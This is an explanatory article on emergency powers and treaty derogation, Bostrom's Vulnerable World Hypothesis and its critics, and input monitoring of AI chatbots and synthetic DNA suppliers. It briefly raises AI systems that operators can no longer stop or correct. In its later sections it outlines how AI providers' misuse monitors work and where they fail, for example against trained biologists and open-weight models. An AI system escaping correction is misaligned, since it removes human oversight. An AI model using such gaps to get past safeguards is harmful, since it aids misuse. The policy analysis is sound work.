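# Emergency powers, derogation limits and proposals for AI-enabled surveillance to prevent catastrophe

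## What emergency powers and derogations are

An emergency power is a power in domestic law that a government may use only in a declared or defined crisis, such as a war, an epidemic or a flood. A derogation, in international law, is a state's formal, notified and temporary suspension of some of the rights it has promised by treaty to respect. Governments have used both for decades against insurgents, terrorists and disease. Some writers and lawmakers now want comparable powers against two newer dangers: biological weapons made with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), and AI systems that their operators can no longer stop or correct. Their proposals range from monitoring whole populations to ordering data centres to shut down. In most countries, such schemes would have to comply with treaty rules, written between 1950 and 1969, on restricting and suspending rights.

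Estonia went through the whole procedure in 2020. On 12 March, the day after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic, the government declared a nationwide emergency situation, to last until 1 May unless it decided otherwise. It moved schools to remote teaching, banned public gatherings and visits to hospitals and prisons, let only permanent residents travel to several islands, and restored border controls with a two-week quarantine for everyone who entered. On 20 March it notified the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, that it was exercising its right to derogate. The notice, which the Council of Europe's *Note verbale* (2020) passed on to the other member states, described the measures, included translations of the orders and named the articles from which Estonia might be departing. According to the Estonian Human Rights Centre,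 those articles cover liberty, fair trial, private and family life, assembly and association, education, and freedom of movement. The same day, Estonia filed a parallel notice with the United Nations in New York, reproduced in the UN's *Estonia* (2020), which added an assurance that the measures did not discriminate by race, sex, religion or similar grounds.

The government ended the emergency on 17 May, about two weeks after its first end date. Estonia confirmed in a second Council of Europe *Note verbale* (2020) that the Convention was "again being fully executed" from the next day. The restrictions would "cease to operate as emergency situation measures", which would not stop a government from keeping one of them under ordinary law.

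### The three derogation clauses

The derogation clauses are in Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on these rights, Article 15 of the European Convention, and Article 27 of the American Convention on Human Rights. Their wording differs in places, but their principles are largely the same, according to *Derogation in times of public emergency*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

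| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Public emergency that threatens the life of the nation; the state must proclaim it officially | War or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation | War, public danger or other emergency that threatens the state's independence or security |
| Extent of measures | Only what the situation strictly requires | Only what the situation strictly requires | Only what the situation strictly requires, in extent and in time |
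| Discrimination | Express ban | No express ban in the clause | Express ban |
| Rights beyond suspension | Life; freedom from torture and slavery; no prison for contractual debt; no retroactive criminal law; recognition as a person; thought, conscience and religion | Life, except deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture and slavery; no retroactive criminal law | A longer list, plus the judicial guarantees that protect it |
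| Privacy | Article 17: open to suspension | Article 8: open to suspension | Article 11: open to suspension |
| Notice | To the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General | To the Secretary General of the Council of Europe | To the other parties, through the Organization of American States |

Privacy is not on any of the lists of rights that can never be suspended, so a state that meets the conditions may suspend it. Estonia named privacy in both its notices, but the closest measures to surveillance it described were checks of travel documents and medical symptoms at the border. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause, and the commission that supervises it has held that an emergency cannot justify limits on Charter rights. UNODC also records critics' reply that several of those rights hold only "within the law", so a loosely drafted national law may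 take away as much as a derogation would.

Two documents explain what the Covenant's conditions mean in practice. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets Article 4 in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) came out of a meeting of 31 international lawyers that the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists organised in Siracusa, Italy, in 1984. Neither document binds states as the treaty does, but both remain the usual starting point for judging a derogation.

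The Siracusa Principles, drafted by experts, would allow derogation only in response to an exceptional danger that is actual or imminent, though courts apply their own tests. The danger must affect the whole population and all or part of the territory, and it must threaten people's physical integrity, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. The Human Rights Committee warns that "not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies", and considers ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly generally enough in a natural disaster or a major industrial accident.

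Once an emergency exists, a state may derogate from rights only to the extent "strictly required". The Human Rights Committee applies this test to how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers, and a government has to justify each measure as well as the emergency as a whole. Even a valid derogation therefore does not remove a right entirely. The Siracusa Principles add that a state may not derogate where an ordinary restriction would be adequate, and may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". This second rule is a problem for any power meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet begun.

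A derogation can be unlawful because it discriminates, even under the European clause, which does not mention discrimination. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated to detain foreign terrorist suspects without trial. The European Court of Human Rights held that the measure was not strictly required, because British suspects who posed the same kind of threat stayed free.

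States also cannot suspend some protections that are missing from the treaties' lists of non-derogable rights. The Human Rights Committee holds that a state must always provide an effective remedy for violations, keep the fundamentals of a fair trial and let a court rule on whether a detention is lawful. So a government that had validly suspended the right to privacy would still owe a remedy to anyone it had monitored more than the emergency required.

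Under the Siracusa Principles, a notice of derogation should identify the suspended provisions, give the reasons and the expected effect on rights, state the period and include the emergency law itself. A state that fails to notify at once breaches its duty to the other parties and may lose defences. When the derogation ends, the state must restore all rights in full, review the lasting consequences and compensate people who suffered injustice. Actual notices fall well short of this standard. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025), the final report of an International Law Association committee that reviewed three decades of state practice, found that governments often file weeks or months late. Of 22 states that derogated from the Covenant over COVID-19, only 15 gave information about the measures they had taken. Estonia was among the more compliant states,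 filing with a delay of eight days and attaching its orders.

### Limitation and derogation

Most treaty rights allow limitations, which are ordinary restrictions that a state may impose at any time if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Article 8 of the European Convention, for example, protects private life and correspondence but permits interference that has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for national security, public safety or the prevention of crime, among other aims. Under the Siracusa Principles, a restriction is "necessary" only if it rests on a ground that the treaty recognises, answers a pressing public or social need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The state bears the burden of proof and must use the least restrictive means that will achieve the purpose.

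A government that relies on a limitation claims to have respected the right, whereas one that derogates admits that it is departing from part of its obligations and promises to resume them. Only derogation requires the government to proclaim an emergency, notify other states and restore the right afterwards. A limitation has no end date.

Two British cases about detention in Northern Ireland show the effect of a derogation. In *Brogan* (1988), the European Court found a violation because the police had not brought terrorist suspects promptly before a judge. The United Kingdom then derogated, and in *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) the Court found no violation on a similar complaint. The right to liberty has narrow, specific exceptions, so a state that wants to go beyond them has a reason to derogate. The right to privacy already has exceptions for national security and crime, so a government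 can argue for almost any surveillance programme without derogating.

That is why courts assess most surveillance as a limitation on a right rather than as a derogation. In *Szabó and Vissy v Hungary* (2016), the European Court judged Hungary's secret anti-terrorist surveillance under the ordinary test of Article 8, as Hungary had not derogated. One exception is El Salvador, which declared an emergency against criminal gangs in March 2022 and notified the United Nations. Its emergency measures allowed private communications to be intercepted without a judge's order.

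The law itself encourages governments to rely on ordinary limitation clauses rather than derogate, so that choice is not always evasion. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Human Rights Committee said that it preferred states to stay within ordinary restrictions if they could. Belgium and Lithuania concluded that the limitation clauses of the European Convention covered their pandemic measures, and did not derogate. Derogating also brings states little benefit before the supervisory bodies. According to the International Law Association committee, neither the Human Rights Committee nor the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has ever accepted a measure as justified under a derogation clause. The European Court traditionally gave derogating states wide latitude but has become stricter, and the Association's committee thinks the range of cases in which a derogation notice would now change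 the result is "rather narrow".

A permanent monitoring programme would have to be justified as a limitation, because a derogation must be temporary. The International Law Association committee argues that this loses little protection, because courts read requirements about duration and domestic control into the proportionality test and should judge a state that has not derogated at least as strictly as one that has. This is persuasive as a statement of the law. But courts apply the test only when somebody brings a case, and people under secret surveillance often do not know that they have one, whereas a state gives notice of a derogation whether or not anyone complains.

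### Domestic emergencies and undeclared ones

Domestic emergency law is separate from treaty derogation, and Estonia used both. An order under its Emergency Act declared the emergency and put the prime minister in charge, while notices to the Council of Europe and the United Nations dealt with its treaty obligations. Domestic emergency law is nearly universal. In 2021, 166 of the 180 constitutions in the Comparative Constitutions Project, an academic database, had an emergency provision, and 123 allowed the suspension of constitutional rights. Other emergency powers come from ordinary statutes, such as the public health laws that Kenya and Nepal used against COVID-19. Typically the executive declares the emergency and the legislature reviews it within a fixed time. Domestic definitions of an emergency vary widely and often do not match the treaty threshold, so a declaration can be valid at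 home and still fall short of what Article 4 requires.

Governments declare far more emergencies than they report to international treaty bodies. By the count the International Law Association committee uses, 107 states declared an emergency at home during the pandemic and 31 notified a treaty body. Of the ten states that derogated from the American Convention over COVID-19, only four also notified the United Nations.

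The remaining states took exceptional measures against the same virus without declaring an emergency. Lawyers call it a de facto emergency when a state uses exceptional measures but neither declares an emergency nor notifies a derogation. The committee describes several ways this can happen. Emergency measures can continue after their legal authority ends, as in Nigeria, where the House of Representatives refused in November 2014 to extend the emergency against the armed group Boko Haram. The US State Department later reported that the refusal had made almost no difference to daily operations. A legislature can also write exceptional powers into ordinary law, as West Germany did when it changed its code of criminal procedure in response to left-wing terrorism in the 1970s. Or a government can deny that the situation is exceptional, as Russia did when it fought the second Chechen war under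 its defence and anti-terrorism statutes, with no declared emergency and no derogation.

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, describes heavy reliance on limitation clauses as another route to emergency powers in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018). This route matters more for surveillance. Each restriction may look defensible when a court or parliament examines it alone. She argues that reviewers have to consider the cumulative effect, because security laws accumulate until the exception becomes the norm.

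Ní Aoláin and the International Law Association committee disagree about whether a state that is in substance using emergency powers must derogate. Ní Aoláin argues that it must, because silence leaves "grey zones" that monitors cannot see into. The committee replies that the treaties say a state "may" derogate and speak of a "right of derogation", and that a state which does not use the right remains bound in full. The treaty text favours the committee's reading. The committee also worries that a formal declaration can make courts and the public more willing to accept harsh measures. But it agrees that undeclared emergencies are hard to monitor, and recommends that UN treaty bodies require every state to report its emergencies, including de facto ones.

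Neither draws a sharp line between a tough ordinary law and a hidden emergency. Ní Aoláin looks at a law's scope and its effect on rights, not its title. She accepts that some security legislation is ordinary regulation, such as the rules on terrorist financing, which brought order to a previously unregulated field. A duty on sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders would probably also count as ordinary regulation. A law that had the state scan everyone's messages would be much harder to describe that way.

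## The argument for watching everyone

A state that scanned every message would still miss what people did away from their phones and computers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system that would also monitor those activities, and describes the kind of danger he thinks would call for it.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. If it did, it could not put the ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

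Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where an electric current, a metal object and two sheets of glass would have been enough. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the physicists would have guessed why, and some would have talked. It could have confiscated glass, but never all of it. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

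The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Formally, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population.

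The default condition is roughly how the world works now. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make any given crime virtually impossible. No mechanism reliably gets states to cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

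### Why the argument leads to policing

A black ball could do its damage in several ways, and surveillance of individuals is a remedy for only some of them.

| Type of vulnerability | How the devastation happens | Example | Does watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning users set it off | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly, since nobody is plotting anything |
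| Type 1 | One person or a small group can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Yes, and it may be indispensable |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain by using a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Unclear; it might make matters worse |
| Type 2b | Very many people gain by each doing slight damage | A much more severe form of global warming | Seldom, since the state can punish polluters afterwards |

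Bostrom discusses artificial intelligence mainly under Type 2a. His example is a race to build superintelligent machines, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. Cameras on ordinary citizens would do little to stop such a race, so his case for universal monitoring applies much more to engineered pathogens than to AI systems that escape control.

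In a large enough population, somebody will want to do almost anything, so whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if they could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

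He considers several ways to avoid such a danger before turning to policing. Halting technology would require ending invention everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research, a policy he calls differential technological development, but this mostly delays the danger. Censorship fails once someone else makes the same discovery, control of materials fails when the ingredients are everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught.

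Changing people's motives would also achieve less than it seems. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows even roughly how many willing people a new weapon would require. A simple calculation reproduces his figures. Suppose the residual is now a thousand people and the number required is between one and a thousand, with every tenfold range equally likely. Halving the residual then averts catastrophe only if the weapon requires more than 500 people, which has a probability of about 10% (log 2 divided by log 1,000). If the residual and the top of the range are both a million, the probability is about 5%.

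The remaining option is preventive policing, in which states would watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. This would also require strong global governance, because a pandemic could start in a single state that declined to police its citizens this way and spread everywhere.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates "a really intensive level of surveillance" with a scenario called the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He says in a note that the Orwellian name is deliberate. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, activities and surroundings in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom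 officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

The scenario includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the system sends an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens and forwards it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. Another variant would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

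Bostrom calculates that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to about US$140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself through savings on ordinary crime. He expects cheaper cameras, storage and computing to push the price down, but he does not show that it would fall so far.

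Such a system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused until a vulnerability appears. A government would have to defend this standby system legally as a limitation on privacy, not a derogation, because the danger would not yet have arrived.

### What the argument leaves open

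Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims that a *general* ability to survive black balls would require greatly expanded policing and global governance, and that this is a reason in favour of both, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against, though readers often take his argument as a recommendation. He writes that he will barely discuss the downsides because they are already well known, and that nobody should infer from this that they are weak.

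Bostrom's most quoted sentence on the subject is also conditional. He calls it "unacceptable" for even a single state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, but he is discussing a biological technology with which one malicious user could kill billions. He would also accept any other mechanism that prevented misuse with near-perfect reliability. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković defends him against misreadings on this point, arguing that the measures Bostrom describes become more intrusive only in proportion to the threat.

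Even so, the paper is easy to misread in this way, because a reader can miss how much Bostrom has set aside. Its summary for policymakers says that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to protect itself against such inventions, and the paper weighs the costs only in the body of the text. Bostrom also remarks that, for the hypothesis alone, a single superpower able to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

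### How much privacy is worth

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu address the loss of privacy, a drawback that he passes over. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they mainly argue for improving human morality by biological means. In a passage that Andersson (2014) quotes in *Moral enhancement won't work*, they argue that people lack the moral psychology to cope with the problems modern conditions create, and they doubt that liberal democracy can make up for this. Sotala (2012) reports in *Book review* that a smaller thesis of the book is that people should be ready to give up privacy to stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

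Persson and Savulescu support the argument by denying that anyone has a moral right to privacy. Their reply to a critic, *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, defines this as a right that others not acquire true beliefs about you. In their view, breaking into your house to acquire those beliefs, or using them to harm you, may violate other rights, but the knowledge itself does not. They argue that if knowing private facts violated people's rights, the idea of an all-knowing and morally perfect God would be contradictory, and they think it plainly is not.

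Persson and Savulescu accept that the common good can justify *legal* rights to privacy. They argue that a state may outlaw stalking because somebody who follows another person for weeks probably has bad intentions toward them. The same reasoning applies to a government that records its citizens all day, since it may well use what it learns against some of them. Treaty rights to privacy are legal rights, so the argument does not show that states may disregard them.

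Sotala objects that the book dismisses the moral right to privacy in four pages and overlooks what privacy is for. Privacy lets people do harmless things that others would punish them for, and gay people long relied on it for this reason. People would also censor themselves if they were watched. Once everyone could see everyone else behaving cautiously, behaviour that used to be normal would begin to look suspicious. Sotala thinks the resulting misery might outweigh even several nuclear terrorist attacks. That is a guess, but the harm Sotala describes would fall on everyone under surveillance, even if the government never abused its power.

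### Few attackers and better defences

Very few people want mass death, which is one reason to doubt that watching everyone is necessary. Bostrom thinks there may well be more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 worldwide, whom no punishment would deter, but he offers no measurement. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some people do want mass death. But most violent groups have goals that massacring humanity would not achieve, and governments can deter them or bargain with them. Bostrom replies that for the worst technologies a single willing person would be enough. This is correct for a weapon that anyone can use, but much less so for one that still takes skill, equipment and a team, since few people would have both the motive and the means.

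Ćirković argues that the number of would-be destroyers is not fixed and that surveillance might increase it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Policing that moved towards totalitarianism would radicalise more people, whose existence would then justify more policing. A character in a novel is weak evidence for this effect. The reasoning about residual risk also counts against its importance, because if halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk only slightly, doubling it should raise the risk only slightly.

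Technology may also favour the defence. Vaccines, protective equipment and clean indoor air could make a pathogen survivable without surveillance of whoever released it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He also points out that an invention's danger depends partly on its surroundings. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems respond to it.

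Bostrom agrees that defensive technology should come first where possible, but says it cannot deal with cases where destruction permanently has the advantage. By definition, a black ball is a technology that ordinary defences do not stop. This definition protects the argument but limits it to weapons against which defence fails, and it does not show whether engineered pathogens are such weapons. Nielsen himself does not dismiss the possibility. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants have never known fire and have every reason to think their world is safe, until someone learns enough chemistry to start a fire that never stops.

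### Surveillance as a route to tyranny

The most serious objection is that a system able to stop every terrorist could also stop every dissident. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and that even a system on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", carries a risk. He answers that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and have it release only the information needed for each decision. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting for protection against Type 1 threats.

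Recent evidence on AI and authoritarian practice is a reason not to rely on the safeguards. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable repression under every kind of government, including linked databases, legal exemptions for the police and human checks that people skip. Moscow introduced its Sfera system to let passengers pay metro fares by facial recognition. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents over protests, and some former protesters reported being arrested before public holidays, when no protest had begun.

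The human reviewer is a particular weak point. The Israeli military said analysts verified the targets its Lavender system proposed in Gaza. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was male. The freedom officer in the Panopticon would have the same job under similar pressure to get through cases. Yet oversight can work, as it did when Amsterdam dismantled its welfare-fraud system, SlimmeCheck, after audits found bias. The comparison cannot show how often each outcome occurs, because the researchers chose systems with enough public documentation and left the study of features that restrain abuse for later work.

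A government that came to power in a crisis would inherit a surveillance project begun carefully in calm times. The cameras would already be in place, and the government could remove the safeguards.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The dispute depends on how the risk of catastrophe compares with the risk of permanent despotism. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 0.1% a year and universal monitoring would halve it, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, monitoring makes matters worse when it raises the yearly chance of permanent despotism by more than 0.05 points.

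| Case | Catastrophe plus added despotism, per year | The same over a century |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| Monitoring adds no risk of despotism | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Monitoring adds 0.05 points | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| Monitoring adds 0.10 points | 0.15% | 13.9% |

If despotism is twice as bad as the catastrophe, the break-even point falls to 0.025 points. If a panicked government would otherwise build something worse, as Bostrom suggests, the added risk could be negative. A system on standby does less well, because it creates some risk of despotism from the day it exists but prevents a catastrophe only if somebody switches it on in time.

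Assuming that the system halves the risk is also more generous than it sounds. By the earlier reasoning about why a smaller residual helps so little, stopping half of all plotters would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. To halve the risk, the system would have to stop about 97% of plotters if the required number of attackers ranges up to a thousand, and 99.9% if it ranges up to a million.

Nobody can measure any of the inputs to the calculation. No catastrophe of this size has happened in modern times, so there is no record from which to estimate its yearly chance. Nobody has built the monitoring system, and even if it existed, nobody could tell from a year without an attack whether it had prevented any. Historians can count dictatorships, but they cannot isolate how much surveillance contributed to them or tell whether a regime will be permanent. Weighing despotism against mass death requires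 a moral judgement. Each input is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so the calculation can neither justify universal monitoring nor rule it out.

It does favour measures that lower the first risk without adding much to the second. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial solutions, such as tracking key biotechnology equipment, checking biotechnology suppliers' customers and vetting staff at certain laboratories. He warns that these would cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time. They would also be much less useful to a future despot than cameras worn by everyone.

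## Monitoring AI services, DNA suppliers and data centres

The partial measures Bostrom suggests starting with are examples of input monitoring, which means watching the few services and materials a dangerous project needs. Someone trying to make a pathogen with AI's help would need a capable model and probably some DNA made to order. A company training a very powerful AI system needs thousands of specialised chips. Relatively few firms supply any of these things, so a government can monitor the suppliers without watching most people's homes or movements.

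How many people this monitoring affects depends on the product. Few people order synthetic DNA, and fewer still rent ten thousand AI chips, but hundreds of millions use chatbots, often for private matters. A company that scans all its users' chatbot conversations is carrying out bulk surveillance, even if no government official sees the results.

### AI services

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Software analyses what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious), blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. If the software flags an account or conversation, a trained employee reads it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The employee can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass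 the case on for closer review. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI also looks for other accounts they hold and closes them.

OpenAI does not report most bans to anyone outside the company. Staff use structured criteria to investigate cases that suggest serious real-world harm, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is a much higher threshold than the one for a ban. For example, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in Canada about eight months before the attack but did not refer her to the police. OpenAI describes its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may never mention a target, a method or a date.

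Imminence is an awkward test for biological weapons because someone preparing a pathogen might work for months, and the police would have the best chance of stopping them early, before an attack was imminent. A lower threshold would catch more plots at that stage, but it would also lead to more reports to the police about innocent people, such as novelists, students and virologists. OpenAI's account gives no separate threshold for biology.

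The police can also request data from the company. Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) gives US authorities the content of conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while a subpoena is enough for other user records. It makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. An officer using this exception must explain why there is no time to obtain a warrant and how the data would help avert the harm. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the warning would be dangerous or counterproductive.

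Other leading developers use similar methods. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its 2025 brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, sorts safeguards against biological misuse by how widely the firms have adopted them. Every member's safety framework mentioned automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. In biology, such a system might look for references to dangerous pathogens or key steps in making a weapon. Only some frameworks mentioned specially trained classifiers, or watching an account over time for repeated attempts to get sensitive information. Checking a user's real identity before unlocking sensitive abilities was still experimental or proposed in mid-2025.

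Another experimental measure in the brief is "tar pitting", in which the system secretly gives a suspicious user slower or worse answers. The Forum warns that this could badly mislead legitimate users. It would also undermine an appeal process like OpenAI's, since people cannot appeal against a penalty they do not know about.

Provider monitoring is best suited to catching a person who relies on a commercial chatbot for expertise they lack. It is much less effective against a trained biologist, whose questions look like ordinary work, and the Forum accepts that filters may often block legitimate science. It cannot cover open-weight models that people download and run on their own computers, because no provider sees those conversations. The Forum expects capabilities to spread as models become cheaper, and says that one company's safeguards may become obsolete once other developers release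 equally capable models without safeguards. Provider monitoring is also not designed to detect a loss of control, because it examines customers' requests and a developer could lose control of a system before it had any customers.

OpenAI monitors its services to enforce its own usage policies, and it sets its own threshold for calling the police. It could change that threshold at any time, and a competitor could choose a different one.

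### Synthetic DNA

Biologists order custom DNA by sending a sequence of letters to a supplier, which makes and ships the molecule. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each one with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. If an order matches the list, the supplier looks more closely at the customer and reports the order to the authorities if doubts remain.

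Screening of DNA orders was voluntary in the United States for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from government guidance in 2010 to Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which made screening a condition of federal research funding, and to a second order in mid-2025, which overturned that condition and left the future of screening uncertain. The White House issued a replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026.

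Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what suppliers must do to qualify:

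- They must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must verify their customers and report flagged orders. The screeners will also report these directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- They must keep records for at least eight years. Those records could reveal a company's research plans, though cryptographic screening can hide some of this information.

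A new benchtop DNA synthesis machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to defeat their screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that, under the earlier rules, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Grantees who break the new rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

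These penalties work only on people who want federal money. NSTM-6 does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to such customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later president could revise it without Congress's approval.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes specialists who welcomed the policy but pointed to further gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers only newly made synthesisers. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use. She also said that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted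 that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

California has gone further in one respect, because its new law applies regardless of who pays for the research. The law, which became final on 30 September 2026, covers anyone who makes synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the state or sells them to customers there. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), violations can cost up to $5,000 a day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) lists the bill as non-urgent, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027.

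The California law requires suppliers to follow the federal framework of September 2024, which the White House replaced five weeks after the law became final. That framework requires suppliers to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect data and publicly attest that they do all this (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). California law therefore relies on suppliers' own statements, an approach that federal policy has just moved away from. A supplier that serves Californian companies and federal grantees will have to satisfy both sets of rules.

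Congress could replace this patchwork with one national rule. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening mandatory for every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to merge the bipartisan bills in the two chambers and to have NIST test screeners against sequences designed by AI, since software that looks for known dangerous sequences may miss new designs. Support is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening together with leaders of DNA manufacturers. The rule would cost the AI companies little and the manufacturers a good deal, but the manufacturers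 have a commercial reason to support it because it would also bind competitors that now save money by skipping the checks.

European rules are further behind. The European Commission included gene synthesis screening in its draft Biotech Act, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported progress among ministers in June, but the act was still a draft under debate in July, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

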